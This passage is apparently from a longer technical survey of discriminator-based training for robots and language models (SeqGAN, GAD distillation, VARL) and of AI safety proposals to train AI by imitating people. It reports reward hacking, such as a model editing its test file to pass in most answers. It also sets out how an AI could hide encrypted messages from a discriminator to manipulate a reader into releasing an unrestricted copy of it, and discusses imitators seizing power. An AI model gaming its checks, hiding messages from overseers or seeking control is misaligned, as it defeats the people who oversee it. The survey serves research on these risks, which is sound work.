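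Zhu and Wang tested one student model on one task and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They also didn't train a student by cloning the same recordings, so their results don't show that the discriminator was needed. In a control run with random rewards, the success rate during training briefly reached 42%, so a temporary rise doesn't prove that a student is learning from its teacher.

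Zhu and Wang also describe two related systems from 2026. FA-OPD first trains a teacher on demonstrations, then trains it together with small students, combining a discriminator's reward with a direct penalty for differing from the teacher. EF-GAIfO imitates demonstrators whose bodies differ from the robot's, and its developers trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot.

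## Language models trained against a discriminator

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models normally learn by likelihood training, but researchers have repeatedly tried to improve them with a discriminator. The first attempts, from 2016 onwards, produced less varied text, and the tests then in use didn't measure variety. Since 2025, researchers have used discriminators to train one language model to imitate another model or human writers. One of these experiments directly compares a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one.

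### SeqGAN and the missing variety

An image generator learns how a small change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's score. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is usually no word slightly different from "cat" to move to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, used reinforcement learning instead, as GAIL did for simulated robots. The generator chooses each token as an action, and the discriminator's score for the finished text is the reward. To value a token in the middle of a text, the program has the generator complete the text N times from that point and averages the scores:

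value of a token = (1/N)·Σ D(completed text)

Training makes tokens with a high value more likely. Yu and colleagues hoped this would also fix exposure bias, which arises because a likelihood-trained model learns to continue real text but then has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Exposure bias is the counterpart in text of the compounding errors in behavioural cloning.

SeqGAN's generator started from a likelihood-trained model. In one test, the "real" data came from a randomly initialised network that could calculate the probability of any generated sequence. The average negative log-probability under this network, where lower is better, fell from 9.04 after likelihood training to 8.74 with SeqGAN. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of the likelihood-trained model's poems and 60% of real poems.

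A model can score well on the oracle test while producing almost no variety, as *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed by lowering a language model's temperature. The temperature α controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/α, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. An ordinary likelihood-trained model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, far better than SeqGAN. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, which is better still, but it produced practically the same sequence every time.

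Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, measuring quality and diversity together. At every level of diversity, likelihood-trained models did better than every GAN trained with reinforcement learning, including the team's own, for which they had tried 300 combinations of settings, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model. The generator's variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, as one would expect if each update moved it towards the outputs the discriminator rated highest. The best GANs had long likelihood training and very small adversarial updates, so they stayed close to the likelihood-trained models they started from.

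Later, *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also ranked likelihood training first. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used a better GAN to narrow the gap, but on one of its measures, likelihood-trained models still appeared to write more varied text.

The quality measure, BLEU, was also flawed, because generated text could match the score of real news without matching its quality. BLEU came from machine translation and counts how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in real text. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted the temperature until their model's BLEU score equalled that of real news, the sentences were often incoherent. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU for sequences of up to five words was twice as high as for real news.

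### Imitating a commercial model from its answers

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, as in Zhu and Wang's experiment with a robot arm. When the teacher is a commercial system that provides only text, the usual method is likelihood training on its answers, also called fine-tuning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method from Microsoft Research. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

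GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It compares the teacher's answer y_T with the student's answer y_S to the same prompt, and training lowers

−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. In an ablation on the 3-billion-parameter student, it gave better results than the usual real-or-fake classification.

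The best possible score is again a density ratio. Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the student does. If the discriminator receives answers 1 and 2 in unknown order, the probability that answer 1 is the teacher's is

τ₁q₂ / (τ₁q₂ + τ₂q₁)

Setting this equal to σ(D₁ − D₂) gives D₁ − D₂ = log(τ₁/q₁) − log(τ₂/q₂), so the optimal score is log(τ/q) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved this in general in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*.

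The student learns from these scores by a method called GRPO. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely. Subtracting the average cancels the constant in the score, so only differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

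In a warm-up before the adversarial stage, the student trains for one pass on the teacher's answers, maximizing their likelihood, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. With both warm-ups, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on the quality scale described below. It scored 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues think that a discriminator much stronger or weaker than the student gives it little useful feedback. A larger discriminator didn't improve the result.

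GPT-4o judged quality by writing its own answer to each test prompt and then rating both that answer and the student's. A score of 50 means it rated the two equally. The table gives results for the largest student on chat prompts like those used in training and on Dolly, a set of instructions from another source.

| Model | Chat score | Chat length (tokens) | Dolly score | Dolly length (tokens) |
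|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

GAD did better than fine-tuning for all five student models on all four test sets. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers in more than half of cases and the alternative's in fewer than 30%. Fine-tuned students reused more of the teacher's short word sequences than GAD students did, but got lower quality scores.

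### Freezing the discriminator

In their central comparison, Chi and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on the student's answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student to raise its score. After about 300 steps, the student's answers were very different from the teacher's and ran up to 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token limit. In the standard version, where the discriminator kept learning, the student's answers did not drift this way at any point in the run.

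The density ratio suggests a possible explanation. In the published averages, fine-tuned students wrote slightly shorter answers to chat prompts than the teacher, about 320 tokens against 329. If the student in the frozen run did the same, extra length was weak evidence that an answer came from the teacher. A discriminator could learn to raise the score slightly for each extra token, which would be roughly right for answers of ordinary length. Its training data included no answers from a student that wrote far too much, so it did not learn at what length to stop raising the score. A co-trained discriminator receives such answers as soon as the student writes them, and length then becomes evidence that an answer came from the student.

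This explanation is untested. The comparison also covers only the two extremes, so it doesn't show how often a discriminator needs updating. SeqGAN had provided some earlier evidence on this. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator's signal gradually became misleading.

### Comparison with a fixed reward model

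Developers train many chatbots with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then usually freeze the reward model and train the chatbot to write answers that score higher. Chi and colleagues present GAD as a way to avoid the reward hacking that this can cause.

A preference model estimates how much people would like an answer, so its score can keep rising as answers get better. An ideal co-trained discriminator, by contrast, stops favouring any answer once the student matches the teacher. It would also give a low score to an answer better than anything the teacher writes, because the quality would show that the student wrote it. Adversarial training therefore has a natural stopping point, but it is the wrong method for a developer who wants the student to surpass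 the teacher.

A discriminator is also easier to update than a preference model. The training program can label new examples for a discriminator automatically, as it does with images, but a preference model needs new human judgments for each new kind of answer. Instead of collecting those judgments, developers often add a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from its original version, much like the restraint that guidance applies to an image model.

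The frozen comparison tested a discriminator that had learned to recognise patterns in one student's outputs, not a preference model. Such a discriminator's scores should go out of date faster than estimates of what people like, so the result is strong evidence against freezing a discriminator but weaker evidence about frozen preference models.

### Stability without a match

The co-trained student avoided runaway answers, but the table shows that its answers were still a third longer than the teacher's on chat prompts and more than three quarters longer on Dolly. On chat prompts, the student's answers had been close to the teacher's length before training, and GAD made them longer, although Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the student's original lengths while adopting the teacher's style.

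The student also outscored its teacher on all four test sets, whereas a perfect imitation of the teacher would score the same on average. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so the student's longer answers may have raised its scores.

Chi and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. This is a sensible way to choose a model for use, but it would have excluded any copy whose answers were too long, which was the sign they had used to recognise reward hacking. The evidence that length stayed under control therefore comes from the plot of length during training, not from the published scores.

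GAD also tends to concentrate the student on part of the teacher's behaviour. In a small experiment, the teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 had several peaks, and the student's could have only one. Likelihood training spread the student's probability over all the numbers, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. The reward log(τ/q) explains this, because its average over the student's answers is −KL(q, τ). If the teacher uses two styles equally often and the student uses only one of them, this divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, while the likelihood loss is infinite. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration useful, since a small model may do better to learn some of the teacher's behaviour well. It is still a mild form of mode collapse, and scoring answers one at a time can't reveal it.

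A student model trained against a discriminator can remain easy to distinguish from its teacher. Ma and colleagues at Meta AI trained a 7-billion-parameter student with GAD and tested the discriminator on the student's newest answers before each of 748 updates. On average, it picked out the teacher's answer in 89% of pairs.

This accuracy sets a minimum for the difference. Let d again be the share of the student's answers that would have to change for it to match the teacher. With probability (1 − d)², both answers in a pair come from the part that the two models have in common, where any discriminator can only guess. Its accuracy is then at most

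1 − ½(1 − d)²

An accuracy of 89% requires d to be at least about 54%. The true minimum could be lower, because the discriminator trains on the same teacher answers more than once and may have memorised some of them.

Other teams take specific steps to limit the loss of variety. In *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to distil a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps. The student learns to do this in fewer steps, with a reward based on the same log-ratio. Training it only to go from fully masked to finished text in one jump made its output repetitive, so they also trained it on partly masked texts. They report that variety, measured as entropy, fell by only about 1%.

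### Keeping the student's old answers

A co-trained discriminator can also lose its ability to detect earlier faults. If it is trained only on the newest answers, its training no longer includes faults that the student has stopped producing. Its scores for answers with those faults may then gradually rise until the student produces them again, like the image generator that moved around a ring of clusters. Ma and colleagues addressed this by storing the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and an earlier answer by the student. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this store, and the other half is new. The student still learns only from scores on its newest answers.

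The store changes what the score means. If h is the distribution of the student's stored answers, the optimal score becomes

log(τ / (½q + ½h)) + constant

Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, but after a sudden shift the student gives it only 20%. An optimal discriminator trained only on new answers would score A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. Adding stored answers that are half A and half B shrinks the gap to 2.01. The discriminator still favours A but reacts less to a shift that may be temporary. With only two possible scores, GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change completely, so stored answers can help only when they change the order or relative spacing of several answers' scores.

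The store biases the reward if the student improves faster than the stored answers are replaced. Suppose the student now gives A 80% of the time, like the teacher, while the stored answers are still half A and half B. A still scores 0.77 higher than B, which pushes the student to give A too often. Ma and colleagues prove that the store makes the reward more accurate, assuming that the reduction in random error outweighs this bias. Their store covers only about 16 training steps, which should keep the bias small.

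The researchers compared both versions of GAD with the same amount of discriminator training. They used two students, four test sets and three judge models, and trained each version with three random seeds. The store raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge, and all 24 comparisons favoured it. The comparisons share prompts and students, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests.

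In the run examined in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% at six of the updates without the store and at one with it. This is consistent with less forgetting, but each discriminator faced a different student, which could also explain the difference. The average accuracy was slightly higher with the store, 90% against 89%, so the student with the better scores was no harder to tell from its teacher.

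In the same experiments, GAD's average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for the Qwen student was only 0.1 points under one judge and 0.5 under another, but 1.9 under a third.

### Correctness multiplied by human-likeness

A discriminator can also supplement another reward. For tasks such as programming, developers often reward a language model when its answer passes an automatic check. The check doesn't look at how the model got there, so training can produce correct but unreadable code, or answers that pass only by exploiting the check. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, describe a method from MIT called VARL, which combines such a check with a co-trained discriminator:

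reward = [1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0] × D(φ(answer))

D is the estimated probability that the answer is one of the demonstrations, and φ selects the features that the discriminator receives. A wrong answer gets zero reward even if it looks human.

Rewarding correct answers with D itself keeps their reward from falling below the zero that wrong answers get, because D always lies between 0 and 1. The log-ratio log D − log(1 − D) averages −KL, which is negative unless the model already matches the demonstrations. If it were the reward, correct answers would earn less on average than wrong ones, and training would discourage correctness. Negative rewards made simulated robots end their episodes early for the same reason. D approaches ½ for a correct answer as the model comes to match the demonstrations.

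Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | What counts as passing | Demonstrations | What the discriminator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Python programs | The program passes its tests | 22,000 human fixes | The fixed program without the model's reasoning |
| Writing stories | A judge model prefers the story to a human one | 25,000 popular stories from Reddit | A short description of the story |
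| Arithmetic puzzle | The answer passes a test file that the model can edit | 15,000 answers by o4-mini, an OpenAI model | The submitted files without the model's reasoning |

The discriminator receives descriptions of a story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead of the full text, because with the full text it would use any difference, including ones that don't matter. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, the model's stories swung between longer and shorter, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Training was steadier with the descriptions.

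This choice also limits what the model can learn from the demonstrations, because the discriminator does not reward matching anything the description leaves out. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote the descriptions and also judged the stories during training. The descriptions were to include assessments of quality as well as neutral facts, so the discriminator may partly have repeated the judge's opinions. The researchers used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final evaluation.

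In the programming task, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about as small as human edits. One faulty program sorted a list in a way that left the variable empty, and it also used the wrong symbol for powers. VARL corrected both faults and kept the rest of the program. Fine-tuning corrected only the symbol, and training on the tests alone produced a new program that was also wrong.

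GPT-5.5 preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. A perfect imitation would be preferred half the time. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better than VARL, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of those by people or the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones on 15 features of style and content.

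### When the check itself is flawed

The arithmetic puzzle tested reward hacking directly. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution in one file and the unchanged test in another. It could also pass by rewriting the test, as 10% of the demonstrations did. Training on the test result alone led the model to edit the test instead of solving the puzzle in more than 96% of its answers. With VARL, edited tests fell to 1% of answers, and the share of puzzles solved correctly rose from 20% to 60%.

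A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, a common safeguard, made almost no difference. The model still cheated more than 96% of the time at both strengths the researchers tried. They suggest this is because the penalty works token by token, and an edited test file shares most of its tokens with an unedited one. The discriminator scores the whole answer, so it can respond to the few tokens that differ.

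Cheating also increased briefly under VARL, around step 30, and then fell back. Damani and colleagues think that the discriminator learned to treat edited tests as a sign of the model once they became common. The density ratio supports this. If 96% of the model's passing answers contained an edited test, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, an optimal discriminator using only this feature would score them

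0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.09

But the same calculation doesn't explain why cheating fell to 1%. When fewer than 10% of the model's answers contain an edited test, the ratio is higher for answers that cheat, so matching the demonstrations perfectly would have brought the rate back up to 10%. VARL did better than its demonstrations here because it failed to match them. Its discriminator trained on stored answers, half from the latest steps and half drawn at random from the whole run, so the early burst of cheating may have stayed in the training data and kept the score for edited tests low. Or the model may have cheated too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

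Multiplying the two rewards was important in this task. When the researchers added them instead, an edited test still earned a full point for passing, even if the discriminator recognised it, and the model continued to cheat. In the programming task, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone. In the programming task, the edits stayed small but accuracy didn't improve. The story model stayed close to human style and won only slightly more often, and the puzzle model rarely cheated but got little better at arithmetic. A discriminator can detect that an edit is small, but to recognise a correct program it would have to determine what the program does. The demonstrations were mostly correct, so an optimal discriminator would have rewarded correctness too. The trained discriminator evidently learned to detect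 the style of a good answer much more easily than its correctness.

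## Proposals to train an AI to imitate people

Some AI safety researchers have proposed training an AI to act as a person would, using a discriminator trained to distinguish the AI's actions from the person's. A faithful imitation should be about as safe as the person it copies. The proposals concern systems more capable than the imitators described so far, so the debate relies mostly on argument and thought experiments.

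### Copying a person instead of pleasing one

An AI can learn a task from people's ratings of its actions, but a capable AI might raise its ratings by deceiving the people who give them. Copying a person avoids this, if the AI can do it. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the reference site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that an AI might be strong enough in some respects to manipulate its users but too weak in others to imitate them. MIRI also regarded imitation as an unsolved problem. Its research agenda by Taylor and colleagues (2016) includes "robust human imitation" among its eight topics, and MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) lists the difficulty of imitating human behaviour among six potential problems with highly capable AI.

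Christiano's proposal has three participants. Hugh is a person who can do the task, Arthur is the AI that learns it, and Eva is another AI that tries to tell their work apart. They correspond to the real data, the generator and the discriminator of a GAN, except that Hugh also adapts. He always completes the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. Arthur has no information about the task and learns only to pass for Hugh.

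Suppose Eva can recognise whether someone has completed the task. Then she can tell Arthur from Hugh as long as Arthur fails at it. Training gets stuck only if Arthur can't do the task in any way that Eva would attribute to Hugh, and Hugh can't do it in any way that she would attribute to Arthur. Christiano concludes that Arthur can learn whatever lies in the "intersection" of their abilities, meaning what both can do without Eva telling them apart. The intersection can leave out a task that both can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection includes no way of moving.

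The safety argument is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Arthur's reward depends on Eva's guess alone, so Arthur gains nothing by acquiring money or influence. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, taking one would also help Eva identify Arthur, because Hugh would almost never do so.

This reasoning holds only if Arthur's reward covers one decision at a time, as Christiano specifies. But GAIL's simulated robots are trained to maximise their total reward over many steps, so their training favours some effects on the environment. This is how agents learned to delay finishing a task when each further step earned a reward.

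Playing the full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Arthur mostly acts alone after training. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, everything pauses before Arthur's action x takes effect. Hugh, who hasn't seen x, studies the situation and produces his own action, and Eva guesses which action came from whom. Arthur should therefore choose every action as if this check were about to happen.

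### When the imitator can't keep up

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compared his proposal with a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Each round of their method trains a linear classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from all the strategies the agent has tried so far. Reinforcement learning then finds a new strategy that the classifier labels as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the agent could do as well as the expert on any reward such a classifier can express, while Christiano was more interested in what happens when the agent can't.

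His example is a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star and the agent can't learn to. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. The agent then spends its training trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score in other ways. The same problem occurred with the robot arms whose discriminator could use the colour of the gripper.

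TRAIL penalises the discriminator for using such differences, whereas Christiano would change the demonstrations. The expert inspects the classifier or experiments to find out what identifies a player as human, then stops collecting stars. Eva then trains again and finds another difference. The expert must be able to understand the discriminator, and may also need help, because a person may be unable to move through the game as an AI does. Christiano suggests letting the person steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

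He also explained why Eva should train against all of Arthur's past strategies. If Eva responds only to the latest one, the two can cycle forever, as Metz and colleagues' generator did on its ring of clusters. The store of old answers that Ma and colleagues added to GAD addresses the same problem.

An imitator trained this way can't outperform its expert, so many safety researchers had dismissed the idea. Christiano replied that the expert can use AI assistants, and so could perform far better than an unaided person. He thought a greater problem was that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means.

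### What a discriminator can check

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives two reasons for using a discriminator. The first is that it can reveal when an imitator is failing. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive, and the imitator can't. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the discriminator can tell the imitator from a person with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy that high shows that the imitator is failing, because a perfect imitation would reduce it to 50%.

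Likelihood training provides no such reference point. If p is the distribution of people's answers and q the model's, the average loss is

−E_p[log q] = H(p) + KL(p, q)

where the entropy H(p) measures how much people's answers vary. Only the second term is the model's fault, but training reports the sum. A model that fills 50 empty Sudoku squares with random digits gives the right solution a probability of 9⁻⁵⁰, for a loss of about 110 nats. On a couple of sentences of prose, the same loss could be close to the best possible. Someone has to know already that people solve the puzzle to recognise that the model can't.

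The other reason is that an imitator that can sample answers from the person's distribution will win half of its games by doing so, however good the discriminator is. It only has to produce these answers, not calculate how probable they are.

### Messages that look like noise

The same article raises an objection. Suppose people always produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator does too, but its photographs contain hidden messages. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, the imitator passes.

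Jessica Taylor, who was lead author on MIRI's agenda, described a scenario in the discussion of *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a forum post that proposed controlling an AI by requiring its output to pass for a person's. Bob has published an encryption key on the internet so that anyone can write to him privately. The AI, which has read the key, uses it to encrypt a message to Bob, perhaps some stock tips along with text meant to manipulate him into running an unrestricted copy of the AI. It hides the encrypted message in the least significant bits of an image, where it looks like noise to the discriminator. Bob suspects that he might receive such a message, so he tries his private key on images the AI has published.

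The post's author had wanted the discriminator to have much more computing power than the imitator. Taylor answered that it would need exponentially more, because writing an encrypted message is much easier than recognising one without the key. The author still thought the scenario very unlikely, because the AI would have to know that someone intended to decode its images. The least significant bits of real images also aren't perfectly random, so a statistical test could expose the message.

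A more careful imitator could avoid that test by selecting pictures instead of altering them. It can use any public rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each picture and gives each value to half of ordinary pictures. For each bit of the encrypted message, the imitator draws ordinary pictures until one's value matches the bit, which takes two draws on average, and outputs that picture. Well-encrypted bits look like coin flips to anyone without the key, so the chosen pictures look like ordinary draws.

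A discriminator with unlimited computing power could detect the message by breaking the encryption. If the imitator always sends the same 100-bit message, only about one in 10³⁰ series of ordinary pictures would decode to it, so the two distributions hardly overlap. But any practical discriminator would still score both near ½.

Christiano drew the general lesson that changing a distribution in an important way is computationally easier than detecting the change. Whoever makes the change has to choose only one way to do it, while the discriminator has to consider every possible way.

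### What would reward a message

Undetectable messages are possible, but training would also have to favor sending them. In a purely adversarial scheme, a message that the discriminator can't detect doesn't affect the reward. Random drift might change features that the discriminator ignores, but it would be very unlikely to produce stock tips encrypted with Bob's key.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he didn't think the lesson about steganography, the hiding of messages, was directly relevant unless someone had a good reason to reward anything besides imitation. The scheme also gave the AI the goal of accomplishing a task, but Christiano saw no need for this. Developers could use only recordings in which the person succeeded, so the imitator would also have to succeed to pass.

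CycleGAN fits this diagnosis because its hidden photographs reduced a reconstruction loss that the developers had added to the discriminators' scores. GAD has no such added objective, but VARL does. A way of cheating that VARL's discriminator couldn't recognise would therefore earn the full reward for passing.

Christiano added that behaviour which training neither rewards nor penalises might still cause trouble, and that he would prefer some positive pressure to do only what people want. The remaining danger is that an imitator that has somehow acquired its own goals could pursue them by choosing among answers that look equally human, and the discriminator's score wouldn't reveal this. The objection shows that passing the discriminator can't guarantee safety, but not that adversarial training would create the motive to send messages.

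### Scoring the person's actual answer

Taylor proposed likelihood training instead of a discriminator. The AI predicts, one bit at a time, a string S that a person wrote. Its score is log q(S), where q(S) is the probability it gave to the whole string.

Hidden messages now have a price, even if nobody can detect them. Suppose the imitator makes pictures with the right code value 1 + h times as likely as they should be, and the others 1 − h times. The person knows nothing about the message, so half of the person's pictures have the wrong value, and the average loss rises by

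−½·log(1 − h²)

If every picture carries its bit reliably, h is 1 and the loss is infinite. If h is 0.1, the loss rises by only about 0.005 nats per picture, but each picture also gives Bob only about that much information.

The difficulty is computational, because predicting a string bit by bit can be much harder than producing one. For example, a person might pick two large prime numbers and write down their product, followed by the primes. An imitator can easily do the same by picking the primes first. A model that predicts the string in order must factor the product to predict the primes that follow.

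In Taylor's remedy, the model gives a distribution p(A) over hidden data A, and a fixed function f computes the string, S = f(A). In this example, A is the pair of primes. In her own example, A is the parse tree of a sentence, which records its grammatical structure. The probability of the person's string is the sum of p(A) over every A that produces it, and there may be far too many such A to add up.

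Importance sampling estimates this sum. After seeing S, the AI supplies a second distribution, q(A|S), over hidden data that could have produced it. The probability of the string is

P(S) = E_q[p(A)/q(A|S)]

so the program draws a few values of A from q and averages the ratios. Suppose a sentence has two possible parse trees with probabilities 0.003 and 0.001, which add up to 0.004. If q picks the first tree three quarters of the time, both ratios are exactly 0.004. If q picks each tree half the time, the ratios are 0.006 and 0.002. Their average is still 0.004, but the average of their logarithms is −5.67 instead of the correct −5.52. A poor q can only lower the expected logarithmic score, so the AI can't gain by supplying a bad one. The second distribution is needed only in training. Afterwards, the program draws A from p and computes f(A). Variational autoencoders, an established type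 of generative model, use a closely related bound.

Arbital calls this approach retrodiction, because the AI must show in hindsight that the person's answer was likely. It warns that an AI may be able to imitate a person efficiently without being able to retrodict them efficiently. In an extreme case, the person runs an encryption program that expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. An imitator can pick its own seed and run the same program, and no discriminator could tell its output from the person's. To score well by retrodiction, the imitator would have to recover the person's seed from the output, which good encryption is designed to prevent. The loss would be about 89 nats with the seed and about 693,000 without it.

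The failure in this example is harmless, because plain coin flips would look the same in any practical test. But human thinking may also contain steps that are hard to reconstruct from the result. If so, an AI trained by retrodiction might imitate people less well than one trained against a discriminator.

### Why the discriminator can't look inside

Another possible remedy would be to show the discriminator the generator's internal computations, where a plan to send a message might be visible. This could help when an overseer rates an AI's actions, because the overseer doesn't have to compare the AI with anyone. It fails in an imitation game, because only the generator's answers would come with a record of a neural network's activations. Even a very simple discriminator could use that record to separate them perfectly from the person's answers, so every generated answer would score near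 zero and the generator would learn nothing about how to answer more like a person.

Developers could give the internal record to a separate monitor and keep it out of the imitation score. The monitor would then need its own standard for which computations are dangerous, and the person's behaviour doesn't supply one.

### An imitator that plans better than a person

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised a different concern, that a model trained to imitate people might learn to plan without human limits. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to predict those decisions will probably learn to plan. It won't plan exactly as people do, and the errors could be dangerous. People plan only a limited time ahead and want limited amounts of most things, whereas a planner without these limits has reason to seek power for almost any goal.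 Krueger worried that a model would learn this kind of planning because it may be simpler to describe, and training is thought to favour simple solutions.

He also listed counter-arguments. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and developers could restrict the model so that it can't plan. If the person knows things that the model doesn't, the model might also learn something quite different from the person's planning.

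Taylor replied to Krueger that if the person accepts correction from others and the imitator doesn't, their actions will differ at some point, and a discriminator could detect the difference. The discriminator wouldn't have to be very sophisticated to tell that a person who has never violently seized control of an AI laboratory probably wouldn't do so in a new situation. Taylor acknowledged that it would have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations, and that subtler plans might be visible only in the imitator's internal states. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such an idealised discriminator in the coming decades, and he was concerned about systems that people might actually build.

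A critic later argued that the recordings would quickly rule out a planner without limits, because people's recorded behaviour doesn't include taking over the world. Suppose a model weighs explanations by simplicity and fit, and the human limits take 1,000 extra bits to describe. The unlimited planner then starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more plausible. If the unlimited planner gives each human decision half the probability that the correct explanation does, 1,000 decisions cancel this advantage. Decisions on which the two explanations agree don't count towards the 1,000.

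Krueger thought the argument was very good but replied that neural networks may learn differently. A network could suddenly learn to plan and might learn the human restrictions only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. A model trained by likelihood generates nothing while it learns, so it would be dangerous mainly if someone used it too early. But an adversarial imitator that learns by acting in the world would be running throughout this period.

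### Would an indistinguishable imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well.

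In a forum discussion opened by Grilo (2024), Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but called this argument weak. He said that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, and that there are no data on what people would do with such power. Grilo replied that people gain power gradually and mostly lose interest in gaining more, and that a good imitator would share this tendency. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted ten trillion dollars without others' broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it. He believes imitators are probably safe because they are unlikely to become that powerful. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want humanity to die out, and that a faithful imitator of such a person would be dangerous.

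Barnett's objection also limits how much a discriminator can help. If neither the recordings nor the imitator's training include anyone with overwhelming power, the discriminator has no examples of how a person would use that power, so its scores for imitations of someone in that position could be anything.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses unfamiliar situations by keeping the person involved. A single mistake can lead to completely different events, so the imitator never stops learning. It compares many possible explanations of the person's behaviour and lets the person choose the next action whenever it expects to learn enough from that choice.

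### Which arguments survive adversarial training

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous. They discuss supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict recorded human actions. Some of their answers depend on this method, while others concern the people being imitated and apply to any method. The last column below is an assessment of how well each answer applies beyond supervised learning.

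| Argument for danger | Cohen and Hutter's answer | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the model that directs its attention seizes control of the world to predict better | Its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the program | Weaker if the generator learns by acting in an environment |
| The model concludes that intelligent beings broadcast its data, and follows their planned "mistakes" | A simpler explanation fits the same data | Mostly irrelevant, since the generator doesn't have to explain the data |
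| Acting optimally is simpler than acting like a person | The recordings contradict it, because people don't act optimally | Holds for differences the discriminator can detect |
| The model continues a story in which an AI takes over | A human author doesn't know how to take over the real world | Holds for a good imitation |
| Planning learned in order to simulate people turns against them | Nothing carries out the plans made inside the simulation | Weaker if training rewards the results of the generator's own plans |
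| A hidden agent imitates people until training ends, then pursues its own goal | Training wears the agent away | Much weaker |

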